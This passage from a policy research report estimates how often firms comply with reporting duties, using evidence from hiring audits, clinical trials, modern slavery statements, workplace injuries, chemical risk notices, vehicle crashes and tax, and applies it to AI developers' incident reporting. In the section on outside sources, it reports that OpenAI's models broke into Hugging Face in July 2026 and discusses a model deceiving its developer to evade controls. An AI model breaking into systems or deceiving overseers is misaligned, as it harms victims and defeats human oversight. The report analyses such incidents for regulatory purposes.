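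The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had identified. Its approach may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. All the compliance figures predate the changes it describes.

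### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The 5% is a publication rate, and the compliance rate could be far higher. Under the city's rules, the law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties because one gives the output slightly less weight. Outsiders cannot see that weight, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

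Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an audit or notice might be missing. The employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have completed an audit and kept it private to limit its legal risk. It may have sent its notices directly to candidates, or published the documents where nobody found them. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a searcher can count the employers that complied but not the ones that failed to.

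The compliance rate depends heavily on what share of the 267 employers the law covered. The table shows the rate for different shares, assuming that only the 14 employers with published audits complied.

| Share of employers covered | Employers that owed an audit | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 267 | 5% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 20% | 53 | 26% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 5% | 14 | 100% |

The compliance rate could be below 5%, since some employers may have published audits that the law did not require. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software fell outside the law.

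Asking the employers does not settle whether they broke the law either. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied an audit. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. If these answers are accurate, almost none of the 26 had broken the law.

Employers have a motive to read the law narrowly. An audit that reveals a large gap between groups could help a rejected candidate or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more than the city's fine. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 ratios in the earlier study's audits were above four-fifths, the minimum that regulators often use as a rule of thumb when comparing a group's selection rate with the highest group's. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them, but fair software would produce the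 same pattern.

An enforcer could find out by asking employers how they use their software. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

### Results of clinical trials

In medicine, it is much clearer which work the duty covers. A 2007 US law requires whoever is responsible for certain trials of drugs and medical devices, usually the sponsor, to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of the end of the trial's main data collection. The register lists more than 500,000 studies, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* points out that most of them fall outside the duty. But the exclusions follow fixed criteria, such as whether the trial is an early "phase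 1" study, and outsiders can apply most of these criteria using the register's own data.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded all the records on ClinicalTrials.gov every month from March 2018 to September 2019 for *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*. They included every trial covered by the reporting law whose results were due, according to the trade news site HealthExec. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of these trials (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail to comply with law on reporting results*, 2020), and for 64% when late reports are included (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*).

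Companies reported trial results on time more often than universities, hospitals and governments did, and the US government did so least often. Commercial secrecy therefore cannot explain most of the late or missing results. Some sponsors probably lack the staff to file or are not in the habit of filing.

DeVito and colleagues found compliance "poor, and not improving", and blamed a lack of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, according to Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. It first sends a "pre-notice" that gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem, and can then issue a formal notice, followed by a fine. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Campaigners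 had petitioned the FDA to publish the pre-notices and start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request on fines.

In March 2026 the FDA took a broader and milder approach, writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to ask for voluntary compliance on more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not completed a quality check (FDA 2026). The FDA's 232 pre-notices in 13 years average about 18 a year. If it had spread 18 pre-notices at random over 3,000 such trials, each trial would have had a 0.6% chance of receiving one in a given year. Sponsors could therefore visibly fail to post results and still face a very small expected penalty.

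An FDA analysis found that 29.6% of trials had no reported results. That figure counts studies "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline, according to Pharmacally's *FDA Shines a Floodlight on Hidden Trial Data* (2026). The 2019 figure was 36%, so reporting may have improved slightly. But the two analyses counted different sets of trials, partly because a federal court ruled in 2020 that the duty also applies to trials from 2007 to 2017. A safer conclusion is that sponsors eventually report between 64% and 70% of covered trials.

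That is still far more than sponsors report without a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the register, and that the American law applied to only four of those trials. Universities tend to report less than companies do, so the law does not explain the whole difference. Even so, the duty seems to have had a substantial effect, although the FDA almost never punished anyone for ignoring it.

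*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind newly approved drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. All 41 trials subject to the 2007 law had results on the register, compared with 10 of 101 earlier trials. For 32 of the 41, the results appeared within 30 days of the drug's approval. These companies were seeking FDA permission to sell a product, so they had good reason to file properly. The sample also makes the industry's compliance look better than it was, because it leaves out drugs that failed, whose sponsors had less to gain from publicity.

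### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies that do business in the country and have a worldwide turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The duty is easy to meet, because a company may lawfully state that it has taken no steps, as Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* observes. The Act sets no deadline, and the government can enforce it only by asking a court to order publication. According to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* (2026), it has never done so.

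Many companies did not publish even this undemanding document. An early count found statements from just over 5,000 of the estimated 9,000 to 11,000 companies required to publish one, according to Just Style's *UK companies failing to comply with anti slavery law*. The compliance rate was therefore between 45% and 56%, a range that exists only because there was no definite list of covered companies. The campaign group that supplied those figures ran the only public collection of statements at the time. After five years and more than 16,000 statements, it reported persistent non-compliance by 40% of companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act missed opportunities and urgent lessons*). Some of that 40% may have published a statement that lacked a required element, such as a director's signature, so the share that published something could be above 60%.

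Large companies complied much more often under the same law. The CFO's *Modern slavery “still not a mainstream concern” for UK companies, watchdog says* reports that the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British company reporting, examined 100 major companies and found that one in ten had no statement. There were no fines, so fear of them cannot explain the 90% rate. Big companies have legal departments that track filing duties, and investors and campaigners who look for the statements. The counts come from different years, so some of the gap may also reflect growing familiarity with the law.

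The content of the statements is weaker than the filing rate suggests. The Council described much of it as superficial. Gad and Young (2026) write in *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* that most of Britain's largest listed companies treat the statement as a compliance exercise. According to government data cited by Osborne Clarke, just over half of the companies set goals in their 2024–25 statements, down from more than three-quarters in 2023. In a 2025 benchmark described in IEMA's *Just one in four global companies disclose finding modern slavery*, 48 companies disclosed a responsible purchasing policy but only nine explained how it worked in practice.

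In June 2026 the UK government introduced a bill that would make six topics compulsory in modern slavery statements, set a six-month deadline and allow fines of up to 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher. A company without a policy on one of the topics would have to say so and explain why. The bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 13 July, and at the end of that month Linklaters' *ESG quick guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements* still listed the changes as proposals. If they come into force, researchers will be able to compare filing rates under the same duty before and after companies could be fined.

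### What separates high rates from low ones

These regimes differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit the figures better than others.

The most important factor is how much a firm can decide for itself whether a law covers it, because this affects both what firms do and what outsiders can measure. A company cannot easily argue that its turnover is below £36 million when its accounts show otherwise, but an employer can avoid the New York law by having its recruiters give a score less weight, or just by saying that they give it little.

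A public list of those who owe a document has a similar effect. ClinicalTrials.gov comes closest to having one, because sponsors must register their trials as well as report the results. Each registered trial has a public entry, so anyone can see when its results are missing. Britain had only an estimate of how many companies the Act covered, and New York had no estimate.

Regulators, journalists and campaigners have limited time, so each firm gets more attention when there are fewer firms. The FDA's 18 pre-notices a year cover very few of 3,000 trials, but 18 letters a year would reach each of ten firms almost twice. In Britain, the filing rate is 90% for major companies and roughly 45% to 60% for all companies. This gap is the best evidence that scrutiny and size raise filing rates, though it cannot show which has the larger effect.

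The evidence that publishing the names of missing filers improves compliance is weak. DeVito and colleagues keep an online tracker that shows every sponsor's compliance record, yet the share of trials without results has fallen by only about six percentage points since their study, if at all. A list with thousands of entries may not embarrass any one sponsor. Naming the only one of ten well-known companies that failed to file would probably have more effect, but none of these studies tested that.

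Sponsors filed most reliably when they also wanted something from the agency that oversaw the filing. They filed for 100% of the trials behind approved drugs, compared with 64% of trials overall, under the same law and with the same low risk of a fine.

### Choosing a comparison for ten large firms

| Group | Can outsiders tell who is covered? | Sanctions | Share that filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers advertising jobs in New York City, 2023 | No | Rare | 5% published an audit; compliance rate unknown |
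| All covered US clinical trials, 2018–19 | Mostly | Very rare | 41% on time, 64% including late reports |
| Covered US clinical trials, FDA analysis, 2026 | Mostly | Very rare | About 70% |
| Trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs | Yes | Very rare, but the company needed the FDA's approval | 100% |
| All companies under the UK Modern Slavery Act | Roughly | None | About 45% to 60% |
| 100 major UK companies | Yes | None | 90% |

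For a duty on about ten large, closely watched firms, such as the leading AI developers, the following rule picks a starting rate:

1. Find out who decides whether a firm is covered. If the answer depends on facts that only the firm knows, estimate the number of covered firms separately and give the compliance rate as a range, as in the hiring example. The 5% should not serve as a base rate for anything else.
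2. If outsiders can tell who is covered, choose the group whose members are most similar in size and public prominence, even if the law concerns a different subject. Here that is the 100 major UK companies, at 90%.
3. Raise the rate towards 100% if the firms need a licence, an approval or a contract from the body that oversees the filing. Lower it towards 70% if the document is expensive to produce or likely to embarrass the firm, since trial results are both more work and more revealing than a slavery statement.
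4. Apply the result only to whether the document exists. Among the trials with results, a little under two-thirds had reported on time, and the Comptroller's auditors found many flaws in audits that the city had passed.

The rule applies when the enforcer is merely inactive. It needs adjusting if the enforcer has announced that it will not act, as US agencies did for some beneficial-ownership and conflict-minerals filings.

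If each of ten firms independently has a 90% chance of filing, all ten will file about 35% of the time, exactly nine will file only about 39% of the time, and seven or fewer will file about 7% of the time. Firms in a small industry are unlikely to decide independently. If they watch one another, it becomes more likely that all ten will file in a given year, and also more likely that several won't.

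## Compliance rates where only the firm knows what happened

Outsiders can check whether firms have met their duties to file modern slavery statements and clinical trials, so the filing rates for these are a poor guide to how often firms report private events. To calculate a compliance rate for private events, researchers first have to find the ones that firms did not report, and they have done this for only a few duties. The best measurements, from American workplaces, suggest that employers report between a quarter and a half of the severe injuries they should, and that large employers report a larger share.

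### How researchers count reports that nobody made

The most direct method is to match firms' reports against records that someone else keeps, such as hospital files or insurance claims. Two lists can also show roughly how many events are missing from both. Suppose employers report 60 injuries, hospitals record 100, and 30 injuries are on both lists. Employers therefore reported 30% of the injuries that hospitals knew about. If they reported 30% of the others too, their 60 reports imply a total of 200 injuries. In general,

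estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

The two lists together contain 130 different injuries, so by this estimate about 70 more are on neither. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an injury's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue, because an employer that follows one reporting rule probably follows others. The matching must also be accurate, since a misspelt name can make one injury look like two.

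A regulator can also offer an amnesty, with low penalties for old violations, and count the late reports. The count shows that firms had been withholding information, but it doesn't give a compliance rate, because the regulator doesn't know what they are still withholding. The count may also include reports that firms filed to be safe but weren't required to make.

The third method is surprise audits, in which inspectors visit firms at random and compare what they find with what the firms reported. The selection has to be random because regulators normally visit the firms they suspect, and results from those visits would make the whole industry look worse than it is. But inspectors miss things too, and a hidden event may leave nothing for them to find.

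### Severe injuries at American workplaces

Since 1 January 2015, employers have had 24 hours to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about any work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Previously they had to report hospital admissions only when one incident put at least three workers in hospital. In *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016), David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, counted 10,388 severe injuries reported in the first year, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations. He estimated that employers had failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries, based partly on states' records of compensation claims, which showed many more.

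Most of the reports came from large employers, so Michaels thought that many smaller ones had not heard of the rule. Others knew about it but expected to lose little by not reporting. One manufacturer tried to hide an entire production line from inspectors by parking forklifts in front of the doors, turning off the lights and telling the workers to be quiet. The inspectors had come because a staffing agency had reported that a worker's finger was amputated.

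Employers who expected to pay little for not reporting severe injuries were right. The standard penalty was $1,000 until 2016, when OSHA raised it to $5,000 and let its local directors go up to $7,000. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department's agencies, found in *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) that OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting between January 2015 and April 2017, with initial penalties of about $5.2 million. Employers reported 23,282 severe injuries in the same period. If employers failed to report the same number again, the penalties come to about $220 for each unreported injury.

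Even when OSHA knew a report was late, it often failed to penalize the employer. The auditors examined 21 deaths and injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the event, and concluded that OSHA should have penalized the employer in 17 of these cases but had not. Reporting was not especially burdensome either. OSHA answered 62% of the first year's reports by asking the employer to investigate the incident itself, without sending an inspector.

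Estimates of the reporting rate vary by state. A Massachusetts study that the auditors cite used compensation records to identify 120 serious amputations. Employers had reported 38 of them (32%) to OSHA. The auditors also surveyed states that run their own safety programmes. One estimated that employers left less than 25% of injuries unreported, and another estimated about 50%.

Michigan provides the most detailed evidence, because its 134 hospitals must tell the state about work injuries. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the hospitals' records with employers' reports by name, company, date and type of injury. Employers had reported 1,260 (43.6%) of the 2,887 hospitalized workers identified from 2016 to 2018. The annual rate rose only from 42% to 45%, a change small enough to be due to chance,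 so having more time to learn the rule made little difference to employers' compliance.

The 43.6% is probably too high, because it leaves out injuries that neither employers nor hospitals reported. Employers had reported only 611 of the 2,238 injuries that hospitals recorded, or 27%. If they reported the same share of all injuries, the total would be about 4,600. The true rate could be lower than 27%, because the hospitals found most cases through workers' compensation insurance, and an employer that handles a compensation claim properly may also be more likely to call OSHA. Any failed matches between employer and hospital reports would instead bias the 27% downward.

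| Employer size | Share reported, of injuries on either list | Share reported, of injuries that hospitals recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 68% | 48% |
| 11 to 249 employees | 48% | 32% |
| 10 or fewer employees | 33% | 18% |
| All, including unknown size | 44% | 27% |

The first column of rates is from Reilly and colleagues, and the second is calculated from their counts. The rates for each employer size are probably a little high, because they leave out 548 injuries at employers of unknown size, and most of those injuries went unreported. Employers seem to have reported serious injuries somewhat more often, since the hospital-recorded injuries they reported generally involved longer stays than the ones they didn't.

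Michigan also shows that detection does not necessarily lead to punishment. The state learned from hospitals of 1,627 injuries that employers had not reported, but it inspected only 130 of those cases. Across all the inspections in the study, it cited 112 companies for failing to report. So even when the state had a hospital record of an unreported injury, the chance of a citation was at most about 7%.

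Large companies do not always comply. Many workplaces must also send OSHA a yearly summary of their injuries, and Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2023) found that an average of 59% failed to file one between 2016 and 2020. OSHA inspected 67 Amazon sites with 250 to 5,800 employees during the audit period, and none had submitted the data. The auditors noted that employers had a reason not to file, because OSHA used the summaries to choose which workplaces to inspect. OSHA inspected an average of 379 of the 239,886 suspected non-filers, or fewer than two in a thousand.

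OSHA could not cite workplaces by letter because it could not tell which ones were required to submit a summary. It also had little time, because a court had limited it to six months for issuing a citation and it sent its reminder postcards three or four months after the deadline.

### Studies in chemical companies' files

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. This duty is closer to AI safety reporting than workplace injury reporting is, because the evidence of danger may be a test result that only the company's scientists have seen.

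By 1991 the EPA suspected that some companies were explaining away alarming results by weighing them against other evidence. Companies complained that the penalties for late reports, which could reach $25,000 for each day of delay, discouraged them from searching their own files. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered them a one-time amnesty. Companies that joined would search their files and pay $6,000 for each late study, or $15,000 if it involved effects in humans, up to a total of $1 million. A company with 167 late animal studies would reach that limit and could submit any others for free.

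About 125 companies submitted thousands of studies in the amnesty's first phase, which ended in October 1992, according to the 1994 legal handbook *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*. For comparison, EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial notices in the 49 years to December 2025, including those from the amnesty. The amnesty's discounts, which are the kind Kaplow and Shavell recommend based on their model, brought in information that companies had not submitted in 14 years of being legally required to.

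Some of the companies probably had not meant to conceal anything. According to the handbook, the EPA and the industry had never shared an understanding of what the law required. Companies in the programme had to accept that every study they submitted was a violation, but a company that had reached the $1 million limit could include studies it might not have had to report at no extra cost. The number of studies therefore shows that reporting had been seriously incomplete, but not how many companies had knowingly broken the law.

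DuPont joined the amnesty and settled with the EPA under it in October 1996, but it did not submit data from 1981 showing that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, passed from pregnant workers to their babies. The EPA learned of the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for residents who were suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005) describes the case that followed, in which DuPont argued that the data merely confirmed what animal studies had shown.

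The EPA announced at the time that it had brought eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e). Four relied on material from Bilott, and the other four on information that DuPont handed over after the EPA filed its first complaint. None began with an inspector finding a document in the company's files.

DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental and educational projects. The theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million, almost 18 times what DuPont paid in penalties for all eight counts. Granta Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, said a judge might reduce that maximum to $16.6 million by counting only the days of violation in the five years before the EPA's complaint, or to $6.1 million by applying a lower daily rate. The amnesty also weakened another count by making it unclear which reporting rules applied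 while it was running. An expected-penalty estimate that uses the legal maximum can therefore be far too high even when the evidence is strong.

Outsiders have continued to find violations that the EPA missed. The campaign group CEH reached agreements with 15 companies that had failed to report chemical imports, which the same law separately requires, and said that the EPA had not identified any of the violations. The EPA also does not always read the reports it receives promptly. In October 2025, it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 chemical-risk notices (EPA, 2025).

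### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems. The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Police and victims usually know that a crash happened, but often only the company can tell whether the system was on.

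Companies also differ in how much they know. In the first data NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers, partly because some manufacturers' cars transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only from a customer. When companies have to report only what they know, the best-informed company can therefore look the most dangerous.

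There is no compliance rate comparable to Michigan's, but the Cruise case shows how a company can report a crash promptly and still mislead the regulator. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging, so its report was incomplete.

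California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. The company later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits was a heavier punishment than the three payments, which totaled about $2.1 million, because Cruise needed the permits to operate. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

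In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months after the crashes. The reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could tell that these reports were late because each one gave the date of the crash, but it could not use this method to detect crashes that Tesla never reported.

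NHTSA relaxed the order effective June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if they cause at least $1,000 in property damage. A drop in reports after that date may reflect the new rules, so by itself it is weak evidence of a change in safety or compliance.

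### What changes when someone else reports too

Tax authorities have the clearest evidence on how to get truthful reports without more inspectors. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns and adjusts the results for income that its auditors probably missed. Its estimates for 2014 to 2016, published in 2022, show how much income people misreport when someone else also reports it.

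| What the IRS receives from others | Example | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld in advance | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, no tax withheld | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Partial reports | Gains from selling shares | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Profits of a small business | 55% |

A computer can catch an employee who understates their wages because their employer has already sent in a form reporting them, but no one else reports a shop owner's cash sales. But people who run their own businesses may also differ from employees in other ways, such as how well they keep records or how they feel about taxes, so the table alone cannot prove that the second report makes people honest.

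For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits found very little evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters warning that it might audit them. Those taxpayers declared more of the income that only they reported, but the letters had no noticeable effect on income that third parties also reported.

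Most Danes therefore had few chances to cheat without being caught, which explains much of their apparent honesty. The experiment also suggests that a regulator gains most from threatening audits where it has no other source to check reports against.

Companies with environmental permits behave similarly. In the Norwegian records that Nyborg and Telle studied, firms admitted to many violations, but nobody could say how many they had left out. To address this, Telle (2013) ran a field experiment with the Norwegian regulator, reported in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*. He randomly assigned some firms to be inspected and others to check and report on themselves. Inspectors found more violations than the self-reporting firms admitted to. Because assignment was random, the inspected firms were unlikely to be worse, so the self-reporting firms were probably missing or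 hiding some violations.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor could provide the second source that self-reporting lacks, but not if the auditor depends on the firm for its income. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories, about half of which stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

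- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so that factories could no longer choose them.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

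The trial shows that people in the same profession, measuring the same kinds of factory, can produce very different reports when their incentives change. It introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

### The outside sources that AI developers face

No institution routinely reports on AI developers the way employers report wages or Michigan's hospitals report injuries. Outside sources report on developers less regularly, and each can observe only some kinds of incident.

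Victims are the most likely to expose harm outside the company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was a technology company with its own records and engineers. Most critical safety incidents, as the state laws define them, involve death, injury or very costly damage, so someone outside the developer would probably know about the harm. They might not know that an AI model had caused it, just as the police may not know whether a car's software was on. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which the laws cover even if nobody is hurt. If this happens on the company's own servers, there may be no victim to expose it.

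Employees are the main source of information about those internal events. California protects staff from retaliation if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. An engineer in another department would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. In Europe, employees can write directly to the AI Office. But a whistleblower has to recognise the problem and risk their career, whereas an employer or hospital sends its records routinely. Whistleblowers therefore make detection more likely, but still far less likely than it is for a misreported wage.

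Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can contradict a developer's published claims about its safety tests. They are less useful for checking on incidents, because they often test a model before release and see only what the developer gives them. Developers generally choose their evaluators and set the terms of access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason, as Gujarat's auditors had, to soften its criticism.

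Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and bar fees that depend on the findings, which removes the most direct incentive to please the client. But each developer will still choose its auditor, and an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The law does not include the random assignment, central fund or repeat checks used in Gujarat. The audits will probably catch missing procedures and claims that contradict the developer's records more reliably than incidents nobody recorded.

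For an incident that leaves evidence outside the company, the closest measured comparison is Michigan's large employers, which gives a starting estimate of 48% to 68% compliance. AI developers are fewer and more closely watched than those employers, so the upper half of that range is more plausible. For an incident that stays inside the company, the closest figure comes from the IRS, which estimates that people declare about 45% of income that nobody else reports. That figure comes mainly from small businesses and measures money rather than events, so a range of 30% to 60% is a better starting point than a single number.

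## How much one visible enforcement case changes what other firms do

A developer deciding whether to report an incident doesn't know how likely it is to be caught or punished, so it has to guess, largely from what it has seen happen to other firms. A regulator that rarely punishes anyone can still influence many firms, because each case changes their guesses. Economists call the effect of punishing one firm on the behaviour of others general deterrence. An enforcement signal is any public act or statement from which firms infer how likely punishment is, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a press release.

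Two studies of American industry found that a single enforcement case reduced violations at other sites by more than half, but a survey of managers found much weaker reactions.

### Fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to report its water pollution every month to one of 23 authorities, most of them state agencies. The records show 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants but only 24 fines for them, averaging $48,000. Based on these totals, the expected fine for a violation was about $2,700.

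In the year after an authority fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all the mills in that state, with effects ranging from 31% to 75%. In the second year the effect shrank to about 27%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill.

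Shimshack and Ward explain the result through the regulator's reputation. Mills raise their estimate of the expected penalty when they see a fine nearby and lower it when violations go unpunished. They give more weight to recent events, so the effect fades.

The fall in violations after a fine is unlikely to be just the end of a bad spell, because unusual runs of violations lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills responded to fines by hiding their pollution. After a fine, mills were no more likely to report violations when an inspector was present than when they were alone. Employees who falsified the reports risked prison.

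Only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so the 64% is a reduction in violations that were already uncommon. The study also left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors. It therefore shows that penalizing firms for pollution reduces pollution, but it doesn't show that penalizing them for failing to report leads to more reports.

### Publicity without a larger fine

In May 2009 the workplace safety regulator OSHA adopted a national rule for publicising violations. If an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the regional office was to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not disclose the cut-off, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty should therefore resemble one with a $39,000 penalty in most respects except publicity. Johnson (2020), in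 *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near those just above the cut-off and near those just below it.

An OSHA press release about violations at one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres, according to a summary of Johnson's research by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he works. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction. That is a large effect for one press release, given that OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

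The 73% estimate is uncertain. Regional offices did not always follow the rule, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, according to Johnson's 2017 draft. The gap that Johnson observed directly was therefore smaller, at 0.43 fewer violations per inspection compared with an average of 2.29, or about 19%, according to the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*. The 73% comes from scaling this gap up to estimate the effect of a release that OSHA actually issued. The gap has a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could be far smaller or larger. The effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years, unlike that of the mill fines.

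Fear of OSHA may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the 2017 draft, workplaces improved only in areas with strong labour unions, which suggests that managers worried about how their workers would respond to bad publicity. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

### What managers remember

Both studies infer what firms believed from how they behaved, whereas Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) asked firms directly for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They chose eight serious pollution cases the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000, with penalties ranging from fines to 41 months in prison. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

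Only 42% of respondents recognised the case in their own industry when the interviewer described it, though 89% could recall at least one fine against another company. The median respondent remembered eight fines across the country in the past year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Of those who guessed the fine in the case described, 68% guessed too low, by a factor of about ten.

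Of the respondents, 63% said they had at some point acted after hearing about a penalty against another firm. Most often they reviewed existing procedures, though 32% of all respondents had bought new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case discussed in the interview.

This can be consistent with the 64% fall at the mills, because most firms are complying at any given time and have nothing to correct. If the 10% to 20% of firms that react include most of those about to break the rules, violations can fall by much more than 20%.

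The survey fits less well with the idea that firms recalculate their odds of being caught and fined. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but managers who thought those odds were higher were not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a case mostly reminds firms that already intend to comply to check that they are doing so. It also reassures them that rivals who cheat do not get away with it, which matters to the large group that Chester Bowles thought would obey only if evaders were caught.

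In a companion study, *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating plants. Years of steady inspection and enforcement had influenced these managers far more than any single case.

### When a promise becomes practice

Safety frameworks are a form of self-regulation, so evidence on whether firms keep such promises is directly relevant. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. It examined which of the facilities that had committed to self-regulation then improved.

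Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. This was also more likely if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

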